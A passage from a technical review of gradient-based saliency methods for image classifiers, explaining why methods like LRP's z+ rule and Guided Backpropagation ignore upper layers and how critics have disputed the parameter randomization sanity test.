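Two groups derived the z⁺ rule in quite different ways. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, treated each neuron's relevance as a small, separate function. They looked for a nearby input where that function was zero, and used a linear approximation from there to divide the relevance. This gives the z⁺ rule for layers that follow a ReLU. They wanted heatmaps to be *conservative*, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score, and *positive*,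 so that no pixel scores below zero. They wrote that the second requirement assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence, which is seldom true of a classifier that has to choose between a thousand classes.

Meeting the two requirements is also weak evidence that a map is right. Montavon and colleagues pointed out that a method that assigns all the relevance to the first pixel of every image would meet both.

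Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, based the rule on a model of human visual attention. The rule works like a random walk that starts at the unit for a class, such as "elephant", and moves down one layer at a time. At each step, the walk moves to a lower neuron with a probability proportional to that neuron's activity times the connection's weight, and it never follows a connection with a negative weight. The map shows how likely the walk is to pass through each location. The researchers mainly wanted to find objects in images, and a map may not need to reflect every layer to do that.

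In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. This may be because the map comes from a random walk, and after enough steps the walker's position depends little on where the walk began.

### Why long products lose the class

Sixt and colleagues proved this. At each layer, the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix whose entries are the fractions of each upper neuron's relevance that go to each lower neuron. These fractions are never negative, so the whole backward pass is a product of non-negative matrices.

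Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each passes 70% of its relevance straight down and 30% across. The matrix for this layer has the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). We apply it repeatedly to two starting vectors, (1, 0) for an explanation of "cat" and (0, 1) for an explanation of "dog". The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they point in the same direction.

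| Layers passed | From "cat" | From "dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.724 |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) | 0.992 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

Each layer averages the numbers it receives, and repeated averaging removes differences. After five layers, nobody could tell from the two maps which class each one explains.

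The theorem states that, with some exceptions, a product of more and more non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of *rank one*, in which every column is a multiple of the same column c:

A₁A₂A₃ … → cγᵀ

If a researcher multiplies such a product by any vector v from the top of the network, the result is c multiplied by a single number, γᵀv. The class and all the weights of the last layers can affect only that number. Software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the number's magnitude, so at most the map's sign can flip. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw this flip when they randomized the last layer.

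Negative entries can prevent this outcome, but they don't always. The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) rotates everything by the same angle, so "cat" and "dog" stay at right angles however many times one applies it. With rows (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.7), however, "cat" becomes (0.505, −0.495) after five layers and "dog" becomes (−0.495, 0.505), which is nearly the same map with the signs reversed.

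The theorem excludes sequences of matrices whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles, and these exceptions matter for convolutional networks. The identity matrix, for example, is non-negative but mixes nothing, so "cat" and "dog" stay distinct through any number of layers. A convolution with a 1 × 1 filter is partly like this, because it combines the feature maps at each position without mixing positions. The numbers at each position then converge toward a fixed pattern, but the upper layers can still make one region of the image brighter than another. Larger filters overlap, which spreads the convergence across the image, though more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

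The theorem describes infinitely long products of matrices, but real networks have a few dozen layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the product's columns agreed to within the computer's rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this convergence only slightly.

### Results on real networks

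If the rank-one argument is right, a method that uses the z⁺ rule should give nearly the same map for every class. Sixt and colleagues checked this on their 200 ImageNet images by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The similarity (SSIM) was very close to 1 for the methods to which the argument applies, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP's z⁺ variant gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

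They also measured how information from the later layers is lost as the signal moves backward. At a chosen layer, they replaced the backward signal with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both down to the pixels, and measured the cosine similarity between them at each layer. Five random vectors for each image gave 1,000 paths. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified method. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, a version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input, and, on VGG-16, an LRP setting with heavy negative weighting. The effect did not require a deep network, since the cosine for the z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999 even on a network with six layers.

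This second measurement is somewhat weaker than it sounds. For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position, so a value of 0.99 does not rule out differences in brightness between regions. The comparison of classes is more convincing because it covers whole maps.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people noticed the flaw because a strange map is easy to blame on the network, and because standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right thing. They also thought the flaw might be harmless in some uses. For example, other researchers had applied the z⁺ variant of LRP to brain scans to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease. Local details in these scans predict the disease, and the scans contain little evidence against it. The method seems reasonable for finding affected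 tissue, but not for learning why the network chose one diagnosis over another.

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for Excitation Backprop. They created a "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of the weights into the "elephant" unit, subtracted its signal from the elephant signal at the top layer, and passed the difference down through the network. The resulting map distinguished the elephant from the zebra. But the lower layers still multiply the difference by non-negative matrices, and once the product of those matrices has converged, the result is the same pattern c as for any other signal. Sixt and colleagues expect the remedy to stop working in a network with more fully connected layers.

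### Why DeepLIFT escapes and PatternAttribution does not

DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference, such as a blank or blurred picture, and sends the difference in class scores backward. It keeps separate accounts of positive and negative relevance, as some of the failing methods do. At each layer with weights, however, it lets them mix:

new positive relevance = (positive weights × positive relevance) + (negative weights × negative relevance)

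For example, if a feature counts against "cat" and a pixel suppresses that feature, the pixel counts in favor of "cat". The rule for negative relevance mixes evidence for and against the class in the same way.

To check that this mixing was what kept DeepLIFT from failing, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. Positive relevance is then computed with a product of non-negative matrices. So is negative relevance, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The theory predicts that this altered DeepLIFT should fail, and it did, as quickly as the z⁺ rule. (On ResNet-50, rounding problems spoiled the measurement in the first layers.) This is the best evidence that the rank-one argument identifies the real cause, because removing the mixing was the only change and it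 produced the predicted failure.

The case against PatternAttribution rests more on measurement. Its starting point is that a neuron's weights reflect the noise it has to cancel as well as the signal it detects. *PatternNet* and *PatternAttribution*, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes them, learn a signal direction, or pattern, for each neuron. Sixt and colleagues write the pattern a for a neuron with weights w as

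a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

where C is the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs, a table of how they vary together. PatternNet sends signals backward through the patterns instead of the weights. Multiplying by C pulls every pattern toward the direction in which the inputs vary most, so the patterns in a layer resemble one another and the signals converge. Sixt and colleagues note that this may even be what PatternNet is for, since it tries to recover the signal in the data.

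PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern. The products can be negative, so the theorem does not apply, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the method must converge. Instead, they examined the matrices for VGG-16 and found that each stretches one direction considerably more than the others, and that these directions line up for some neighboring layers. They observed directly that PatternAttribution's maps ignored the later layers of these networks, but they had only one set of learned patterns, and whether this would happen in every network is an open question.

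Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad also fall outside the theorem, because they clip the signal, which is not the same as multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Nie and colleagues' explanation applies to these methods.

### "LRP" names several different methods

Whether LRP passes the randomization test depends on which rule the researcher used. The common variants belong to the *αβ family*, which divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by β, and subtracts the second from the first. α − β is always 1, so the total relevance stays the same. The table applies four rules to the neuron from the earlier example, which had a relevance of 12 and inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −1.

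| Variant | Relevance handed down | What Sixt and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z, which divides by the plain sum | 12, 4, −4 | Does not converge |
| α = 1, β = 0 (the z⁺ rule) | 9, 3, 0 | Converges very fast |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 18, 6, −12 | Still converges |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 45, 15, −48 | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50; noisy maps |

In networks built from ReLUs, max-pooling and ordinary layers, LRP-z gives the same map as gradient times input. It therefore avoids the rank-one problem, but the mixed results for gradient times input from 2018 also apply to it.

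Some practitioners combine the rules, using LRP-z for the fully connected layers and an αβ rule for the convolutional ones. When the weights of VGG-16 were randomized, the combined maps mostly became brighter in some regions and darker in others, while the fine details stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem. Users of combined LRP on VGG-16 can therefore trust the location of bright regions somewhat, but the fine details within them much less.

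### Information used instead of scores

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, agree that these maps hardly change when the upper weights are random, but they think critics have misread them. In their view, a modified backpropagation map shows which information from the input the network used, not how important each pixel was.

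Zheng and colleagues generalized an argument by Nie and colleagues. They define a *negative filtering rule* as any backward rule that deletes terms from the gradient so that the result aligns more closely with the layer's own activity. Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule are all examples. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any such rule approximately returns the image, provided the weights are equally likely to point in any direction. They then proved that if the signal arriving at a layer matches that layer's activity, the signal leaving it matches the input better than a random signal would. This alignment carries from each layer to the next even when the upper weights are random, so the map stays the same.

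This account covers methods that the rank-one theorem leaves out, and experiments supported some of its predictions. Zheng and colleagues replaced VGG-16's weights with random numbers drawn from different distributions. The maps matched the input about equally well for Gaussian and non-Gaussian weights when the distribution favored no direction, and clearly less well when it favored some directions. They count this against the proof by Nie and colleagues, but that proof covers only Gaussian weights, so it implies nothing about other distributions.

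Zheng and colleagues also challenged the rank-one argument with an experiment that set most of the weights to zero instead of randomizing them. They kept 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter, and the maps lost much of their content. They say the rank-one argument implies that no change to the top layers should matter, but this overstates what Sixt and colleagues proved. Deleting nearly all the weights can produce the zero and orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. It also probably leaves whole regions of the image without any signal from the upper layers, and Sixt and colleagues had already said that these layers can affect regional brightness.

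These maps can still show what gets through the convolutional layers. In a trained network, they drop the leaves and branches behind a bird and keep the bird's edges, which suggests that the background did not get through. Zheng and colleagues also fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a classifier of small images. The network's decision stayed much the same for some images and changed sharply for others. The network had been right more often on the images where its decision stayed the same. The maps might therefore help indicate when a prediction is likely to be right, though the comparison that Zheng and colleagues report is with deleting low-scoring pixels. Since the maps look so much like edge drawings, it would also be useful to test the network on the output of an ordinary edge detector.

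The new reading still doesn't justify using the maps to explain a network's choice, which is what most people wanted them for. In the two-pixel example, the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" both highlight the bright pixel, so they don't show why the network chose "cat". Even saying that the network "used" the highlighted information is too strong. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, maps matched the input better in random networks than in trained ones, and a random network has learned nothing that it could use the image for. The evidence better supports a more modest description, that the maps show roughly what gets through the network's lower layers. This may help someone who wants to know which parts of the image a network can still detect.

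## Why maps multiplied by the input keep looking like the image

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use the true gradient, without clipping anything on the way back through the network, so the gradient changes as soon as the top layer is random. But they then multiply it by the image, or by the difference between the image and a reference, which can make the image reappear in the map regardless of the weights. A pixel with a value of 0 gets a score of 0 in any network, and a bright pixel tends to get a larger score than a dim one.

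### A row of five pixels

This example uses a row of five pixels with an object in the middle and black on both sides. The two random gradients below represent two networks with different random weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First random gradient | 0.7 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Second random gradient | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
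| First gradient times input | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second gradient times input | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |

The absolute values of the two gradients have a rank correlation of exactly 0. The absolute values of the two maps rank the five pixels identically, so their correlation is 1, and as heat maps they would show the same object. With the signs kept, the correlation between the maps is 0.05, because two of the three object pixels have switched between counting for the class and counting against it.

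Integrated Gradients with a black reference works the same way, except that an average gradient takes the place of the gradient.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They multiplied an image by two different sets of random numbers, and the image dominated the products even when the random numbers changed drastically. They had shown this on MNIST in the manuscript, and a reviewer suspected that it held mainly there because so much of each picture is black. The published version reports the same finding for ImageNet photographs.

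The reviewer's main objection was that these methods treat zero as special. In a handwritten digit, zero means no stroke, but in a photograph black is a color like any other. Some software also rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1 before passing them to the network, in which case gradient times input can never give mid-gray pixels any credit.

### The linear case

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = w · x. The plain gradient is w, so a model with random weights gives a map of pure noise. For Integrated Gradients, Adebayo and colleagues print

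(x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ wα dα = (x − x′) ⊙ w/2

The answer should be (x − x′) ⊙ w, without the extra α. The gradient of a linear model is w at every point on the line from the reference to the image, so its average is also w. The α probably comes from differentiating with respect to the image x instead of the point on the line, which moves only α times as far as x does.

Only the full product satisfies completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output. In the two-pixel model, the output rises from 0 for a black image to 0.6. The full product gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6, while the printed formula gives 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3.

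The version the researchers posted in 2020 still contains the slip, but it affects only the scale of the map. They rescaled every map before comparing it with another, so none of their results depend on the slip. They are also right that, for the linear model with random weights, Integrated Gradients returns a noisy version of the input image.

### The dispute over signs

Before the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random networks gave explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. They measured similarity numerically only by rank correlation, averaged over 200 images for each dataset.

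Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in June 2018 with *A Note about*. They traced the workshop paper's result to two choices in its analysis, dropping the signs of the scores and including pixels whose score was bound to be zero.

Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black reference, all those pixels score zero in every network, and sharing so many zeros pushes up the rank correlation. Suppose that two long lists of positive random numbers are unrelated except that a share p of their entries is zero in both. Their rank correlation is then about

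3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.5 this gives 0.86, and for p = 0.8 it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly compared random lists as long as an MNIST image and found a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were shared zeros. So two unrelated networks would produce a figure near 1 on MNIST.

They then repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images and measured the correlation in three ways.

| What they compared | Correlation once the network was random |
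|---|---|
| Sizes of the scores, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Sizes of the scores, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0 |

The middle figure fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized, then stayed there. To find out why it fell no further, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by pairs of random vectors, without using a network, and got an average correlation of 0.424. The image alone therefore accounts for all the remaining similarity. The shared zeros have little effect on the signed figure because they fall in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive scores.

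This is a convincing account of the MNIST numbers, though it covers only one method and one dataset. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and unsigned rank correlations in the NeurIPS paper, and they said this addressed the reply. On Inception v3, the unsigned correlation stayed high, but the signed curves for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell to about zero and coincided with the curve for the plain gradient, a method that passed. By the signed measure, there is no reason to treat the three methods differently.

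However, restoring the signs does not remove all the similarity. The researchers also kept the signs when they computed SSIM and compared the histograms of gradients, and both measures stayed fairly high, probably partly because maps with the same input factor tend to be blank in the same places, which raises SSIM.

Later accounts tend to mention only one side of this split. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, write that the 2018 tests used unsigned maps and that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept. This description fits the workshop paper better than the NeurIPS paper, which already included the signed result.

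Some researchers still drop the signs of the scores before comparing maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascade on absolute values, on the grounds that sign conventions may differ between the original and randomized maps. That is a poor reason for Integrated Gradients, where a positive score always means that the pixel raised the output. When every layer of ResNet-50 was randomized, Integrated Gradients was one of the two methods whose maps kept the most of their original ranking. On VGG-16, LRP-ε kept the most, with a correlation of 0.341. In ReLU networks LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input, so the input factor could well explain much of that correlation.

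### What brightness leaves out

An analyst who looks only at each pixel's brightness in the map would still make a serious mistake, because brightness doesn't show whether a stroke of the digit raised or lowered the score for "8". In the five-pixel example, the fourth pixel has nearly the same brightness for both networks, but it supports the class in one and opposes it in the other.

Sundararajan and Taly suggested showing positive and negative scores in separate color channels. When they did this for MNIST, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random. The trained network's maps marked whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. Separate channels are an improvement, but the evidence is a few pictures, and a viewer would need to know what a trained network's map should look like to find a random network's map suspicious.

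The usual display also hides the total. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached 0 as they randomized more of the network. Stretching every map to the same range of brightness removes that warning. (The random weights in their experiment were very small, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which probably helped to shrink the sum, so other ways of randomizing might not give such a clear signal.)

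Adebayo and colleagues conceded that their rescaling hid the total, but argued that it would not change how people perceive the pictures. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that researchers needed to work on better displays.

The original display for Integrated Gradients made the problem worse. For their ImageNet examples, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the photograph's pixels by the scores, so the image entered twice, once in the formula and once in the display. They handled the retinal photographs better, overlaying positive scores in green and negative ones in red on a gray version of the image, which let them see that the inside of a lesion counted against the predicted grade while its edge counted in favor.

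### Leaving the input out

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) noted that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, but that nobody knew how much of the sharpness came from the image itself. They gave a better reason for multiplying, which is the difference between sensitivity and contribution that the two-pixel model showed. They call maps without the multiplication *local* attributions and maps with it *global* ones.

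In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the input factor in the cascade by comparing ordinary Integrated Gradients, which is global, with a local version that leaves out x − x′. On an Inception network, the local maps looked random from the third step onward, while the global maps kept the shape of the object. SSIM for the local version was almost half that of the global one, but rank correlation was near zero for both as soon as the last layer was randomized. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the global maps still showed the digit, while the local ones barely did.

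This is the most direct evidence for the input factor, because the two versions differ only in that factor. The samples were small, with SSIM scores averaged over ten images, but the result agrees with the arithmetic and with the experiments that used random vectors.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the same cascade on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. This time the maps changed with or without the input factor, and the median cosine similarity between the original and randomized maps was close to zero in both cases.

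The difference comes from how a network represents a word. It uses a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the method scores every number in the list. To get one score per word, the researchers added these scores up. Suppose a word's embedding is (0.6, −0.5). A gradient of (1, 1) gives a total of 0.1, a gradient of (1, −1) gives 1.1, and a gradient of (−1, 1) gives −1.1. When the gradients differ only in sign, the input fixes the size of each product but not the sum. A black pixel's total is zero whatever the gradient, because all three of its color values are zero.

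Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images, but their results support a narrower claim. They mostly used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, which measure different kinds of similarity. Rank correlation, which they computed for both, had a median near zero in both cases. The difference is that an image's outline stays visible in the map while the signed scores change, and text has no such outline.

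### Method, display or question

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients keep information about the upper layers in their signed scores. Much of their failure therefore comes from the display, which discards the signs and the total and leaves the part of the map that depends least on the network. Guided Backpropagation failed differently, because it discards information about the upper layers during the backward pass, and no way of drawing its maps can restore it.

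The rest of the resemblance comes from the question these maps answer, which is how much each pixel added compared with a black image. As Ancona and colleagues point out, the input is a factor even in the simple method of replacing one pixel with zero and measuring the drop in the score. Blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the outline of the object is a legitimate part of the answer. But the outline is not evidence of what the network learned, because a random network would give nearly the same one. To find out what training did, a reader can look at the signs of the map's values or compare the maps with and without the input factor, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise.

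One limitation does come from the methods, or at least from the choice of reference. If a network relies on a dark region, a map made with a black reference will not show it. In Ancona and colleagues' map of a handwritten 0, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the ring, which is possible only if the background pixels differed from the reference. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels, the network's score eventually fell further than it did with the one-pixel-at-a-time method, so the empty space probably mattered to the network. If the background had matched the reference, Integrated Gradients would have given that space a score of exactly zero.

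## What the randomization test gets wrong

A method's result on the model parameter randomization test depends on how well its maps reflect the network, but also on how noisy the maps are, which layers the researcher randomizes, what task the network learned and how the researcher measures similarity. Some of these factors let bad methods pass and others may make good methods fail, so they don't all count against the 2018 verdicts in the same way.

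### Noisy maps get the best scores

Binder and colleagues, whose 2022 preprint became a paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2023, found a weakness in the formula for SSIM. For matching patches of two maps A and B, the formula is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's average score, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches (how far their scores rise and fall together), and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two averages are equal, the first fraction is 1. With both variances at 0.05 and C₂ at 0.001, identical patches then have a covariance of 0.05 and an SSIM of 1. The SSIM falls to 0.505 when the covariance is 0.025, and to 0.01 when the covariance is 0.

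Binder and colleagues proved that no pair of maps with non-negative covariance scores lower than an unrelated pair. Rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps have the same weakness. Random noise therefore gets the best possible score on the test.

A practical concern is that gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they statistically resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. The same network and image always give the same gradient map, so the map isn't random, but changing the weights can rearrange its speckles. This lowers the similarity score whether or not the speckles meant anything.

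Noise makes maps less alike, so it might explain why the plain gradient passed, but it can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same. It also seems to account for little of the difference between methods. Hedström and colleagues tested this with *Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomization test), which averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The similarity scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose considerably, while those of modified backpropagation methods barely moved. Yet the largest gap between methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, though averaging may have left some noise behind.

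### How much a faithful map should change

Binder and colleagues also argued that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network as it was, so even a faithful map should change only partly. They wrote the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the trained lower part and g is the upper part that the researcher randomizes. If φ does not respond to some pixel, the whole network can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomization.

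To illustrate this, they randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 five times and made LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. In the tench photograph, the lake, the grass and the skin of the person holding the fish got little relevance every time, and the outlines of the fish and the fingers stayed visible. A map of the total activity at layer 12, which doesn't depend on any class, already showed a similar pattern.

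Strongly active channels also tend to survive randomization. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and every strong input is at least ten times as large as every weak one. If the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the weak inputs have at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map too. The proof covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples to extend it to whole networks.

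Their last reason applies to networks with *skip connections*, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing such a layer leaves the copy intact. Binder and colleagues randomized single convolutional layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and plotted the logits of all 1,000 classes before and after randomization for three images. They reported a "significant correlation" between the two sets of logits but gave no coefficients. When they randomized a layer near the top, the LRP map for the correct class also stayed largely the same. The part of the map that came through the random weights changed a lot, but it was weaker than the part that came through the skip connection, which hardly changed.

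These arguments show that a similarity of zero is the wrong target, but not that a similarity near 1 is acceptable. Two functions g built on the same φ can use the same features in opposite ways, as the "cat" and "dog" scores did in the two-pixel example.

The ResNet-34 result also applies more to randomizing one layer at a time than to the cascade, because the output layer kept its trained weights in that experiment, whereas the cascade randomizes it first. Hedström and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.1%, as soon as they randomized the output layer. VGG-16, on which Guided Backpropagation clearly failed, has no skip connections.

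Binder and colleagues suggested that randomizing from the bottom up might work better, because it destroys the strong features first. When Hedström and colleagues tried this, similarity fell faster for every method and the differences between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation and LRP's z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, now looked much more sensitive. However, Guided Backpropagation is already known to depend on the lower layers, so randomizing them first changes its maps before the test reaches the layers it ignores.

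### Guided Backpropagation does well when researchers blur the image

Binder and colleagues began their investigation because two kinds of test ranked saliency methods differently. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for each method's map, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with a blurred copy. If a map correctly marks the regions the network needs, the network's score for the class should fall quickly. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, whereas the order was roughly reversed in the randomization test.

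This is a point in favor of Guided Backpropagation, but both results can be right. Since most ImageNet photographs show one main object, even a map that ignores the class will direct the blurring to that object. Blurring may also favor maps that resemble edge drawings, because it removes texture and detail but leaves flat regions almost unchanged. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have shown how much of the advantage comes from finding edges, but Binder and colleagues did not do this. They acknowledge that altered images are partly implausible and that different alterations give different results.

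### When every picture shows one object

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes failures on the randomization test to the tasks used. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit. If a random network happens to represent its input well, faithful maps of the random and trained networks could both highlight the digit. The maps would then match, and the method would fail the test even though both maps were faithful.

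They described the problem with a causal graph. The task T affects both the trained model M and the images X on which the researcher makes maps, and M and X together determine the map S:

T → M → S and T → X → S

The model and the map are therefore connected by a second route, which runs from M back to T and then forward through X to S. In causal inference this is called a *back-door path*, and the standard way to remove its influence is to compare models within each task and then average over tasks:

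Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random one, and the last factor is the probability that image x came from task t. The 2018 experiments are the case where every task is ordinary.

The difficulty is that a result from one task may not hold for another, and the formula describes that well enough. "Confounding" is not quite the right name for this, because the 2018 researchers chose when to use the trained network and when to use the random one, and they used the same images for both, so the task could not have influenced that choice.

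Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete images. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the digit and a second to classify the addition. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify only the one from a chosen group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

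Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well on these tasks. Both methods highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in a random one. For the digits with added shapes, they highlighted whichever object the network had learned to classify.

Yona and Greenfeld's results show that Guided Backpropagation can reveal that a network has learned to ignore part of an image. But they presented only example pictures, without similarity scores, and compared whole networks. Under the corrected 2018 finding, Guided Backpropagation's maps can change when the lower layers change, and training on a different task can change those layers. Yona and Greenfeld did not randomize the upper layers alone, so they did not test the claim that remained after the correction, which is about the upper layers.

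The revised test is also very easy to pass, since a method only has to respond to the network on at least one task. Yona and Greenfeld recognized this and concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

The test's result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a variant of Guided Backpropagation to several object detectors and singled out one as failing when all its weights were random. A result from one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another unless a theory explains why it should carry over.

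### A rule that makes almost any method pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a fix called *competition for pixels*. They had noticed that gradient times input drew a recognizable 3 in its maps of a handwritten 3, whichever digit the map was meant to explain. Their rule therefore computes a map for every class and keeps a pixel in two cases only:

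- its score for the chosen class is positive and higher than its score for every other class
- its score for the chosen class is negative and lower than its score for every other class

All other pixels become zero. In this example, the network has classified an image as a 3.

| | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "8" | Final map for "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
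| Pixel 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The second pixel supports "3", but it supports "8" more, so the rule removes it. Scores for different classes are comparable because gradient times input satisfies completeness in ReLU networks without biases. Gupta and Arora found that completeness also holds approximately, up to a scaling factor, in a network with biases.

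The rule blanks the map of a random network almost automatically. With k classes and random gradients, every class is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel, so Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel becomes zero at 1 − 1/k. The chance should be nearer 1 − 2/k, because a pixel is also kept if the class being explained has the lowest negative score, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes that leaves only about two pixels in a thousand.

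In their experiments on VGG-19, the map of a bird went nearly blank when the output layer was randomized, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. Adding competition to LRP also removed much of the bird from its map. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the rule erased the digit from the map.

Comparing classes is sensible, because many people who look at a map want to know why the network chose one class *over* another, but passing the test is poor evidence that the resulting map is right. A fake method that ignores which pixels mattered can easily pass. It gives each pixel a share of the class's logit in proportion to the pixel's brightness, so the scores add up to the logit and satisfy completeness exactly. In a trained network, the predicted class has the highest logit, so it wins every pixel that isn't black, and the map is the photograph. Once the output layer is random,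 the same class will probably have neither the highest nor the lowest logit, so it wins no pixels and the map goes blank.

Gupta and Arora's evidence that competition keeps the right pixels in a trained network consists of a simplified model with random vectors, plus pictures they judged to be about as good as the originals. In the CVPR version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method's settings against the randomization test may select the noisiest settings.

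### The same maps under different measures

In 2018, whether Integrated Gradients passed depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, and Grad-CAM would have failed if judged by SSIM alone. The measures disagree more sharply in *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), which describes a small medical image classifier with built-in maps. The classifier divides an image into 196 patches, and its map gives each patch a positive share of the total.

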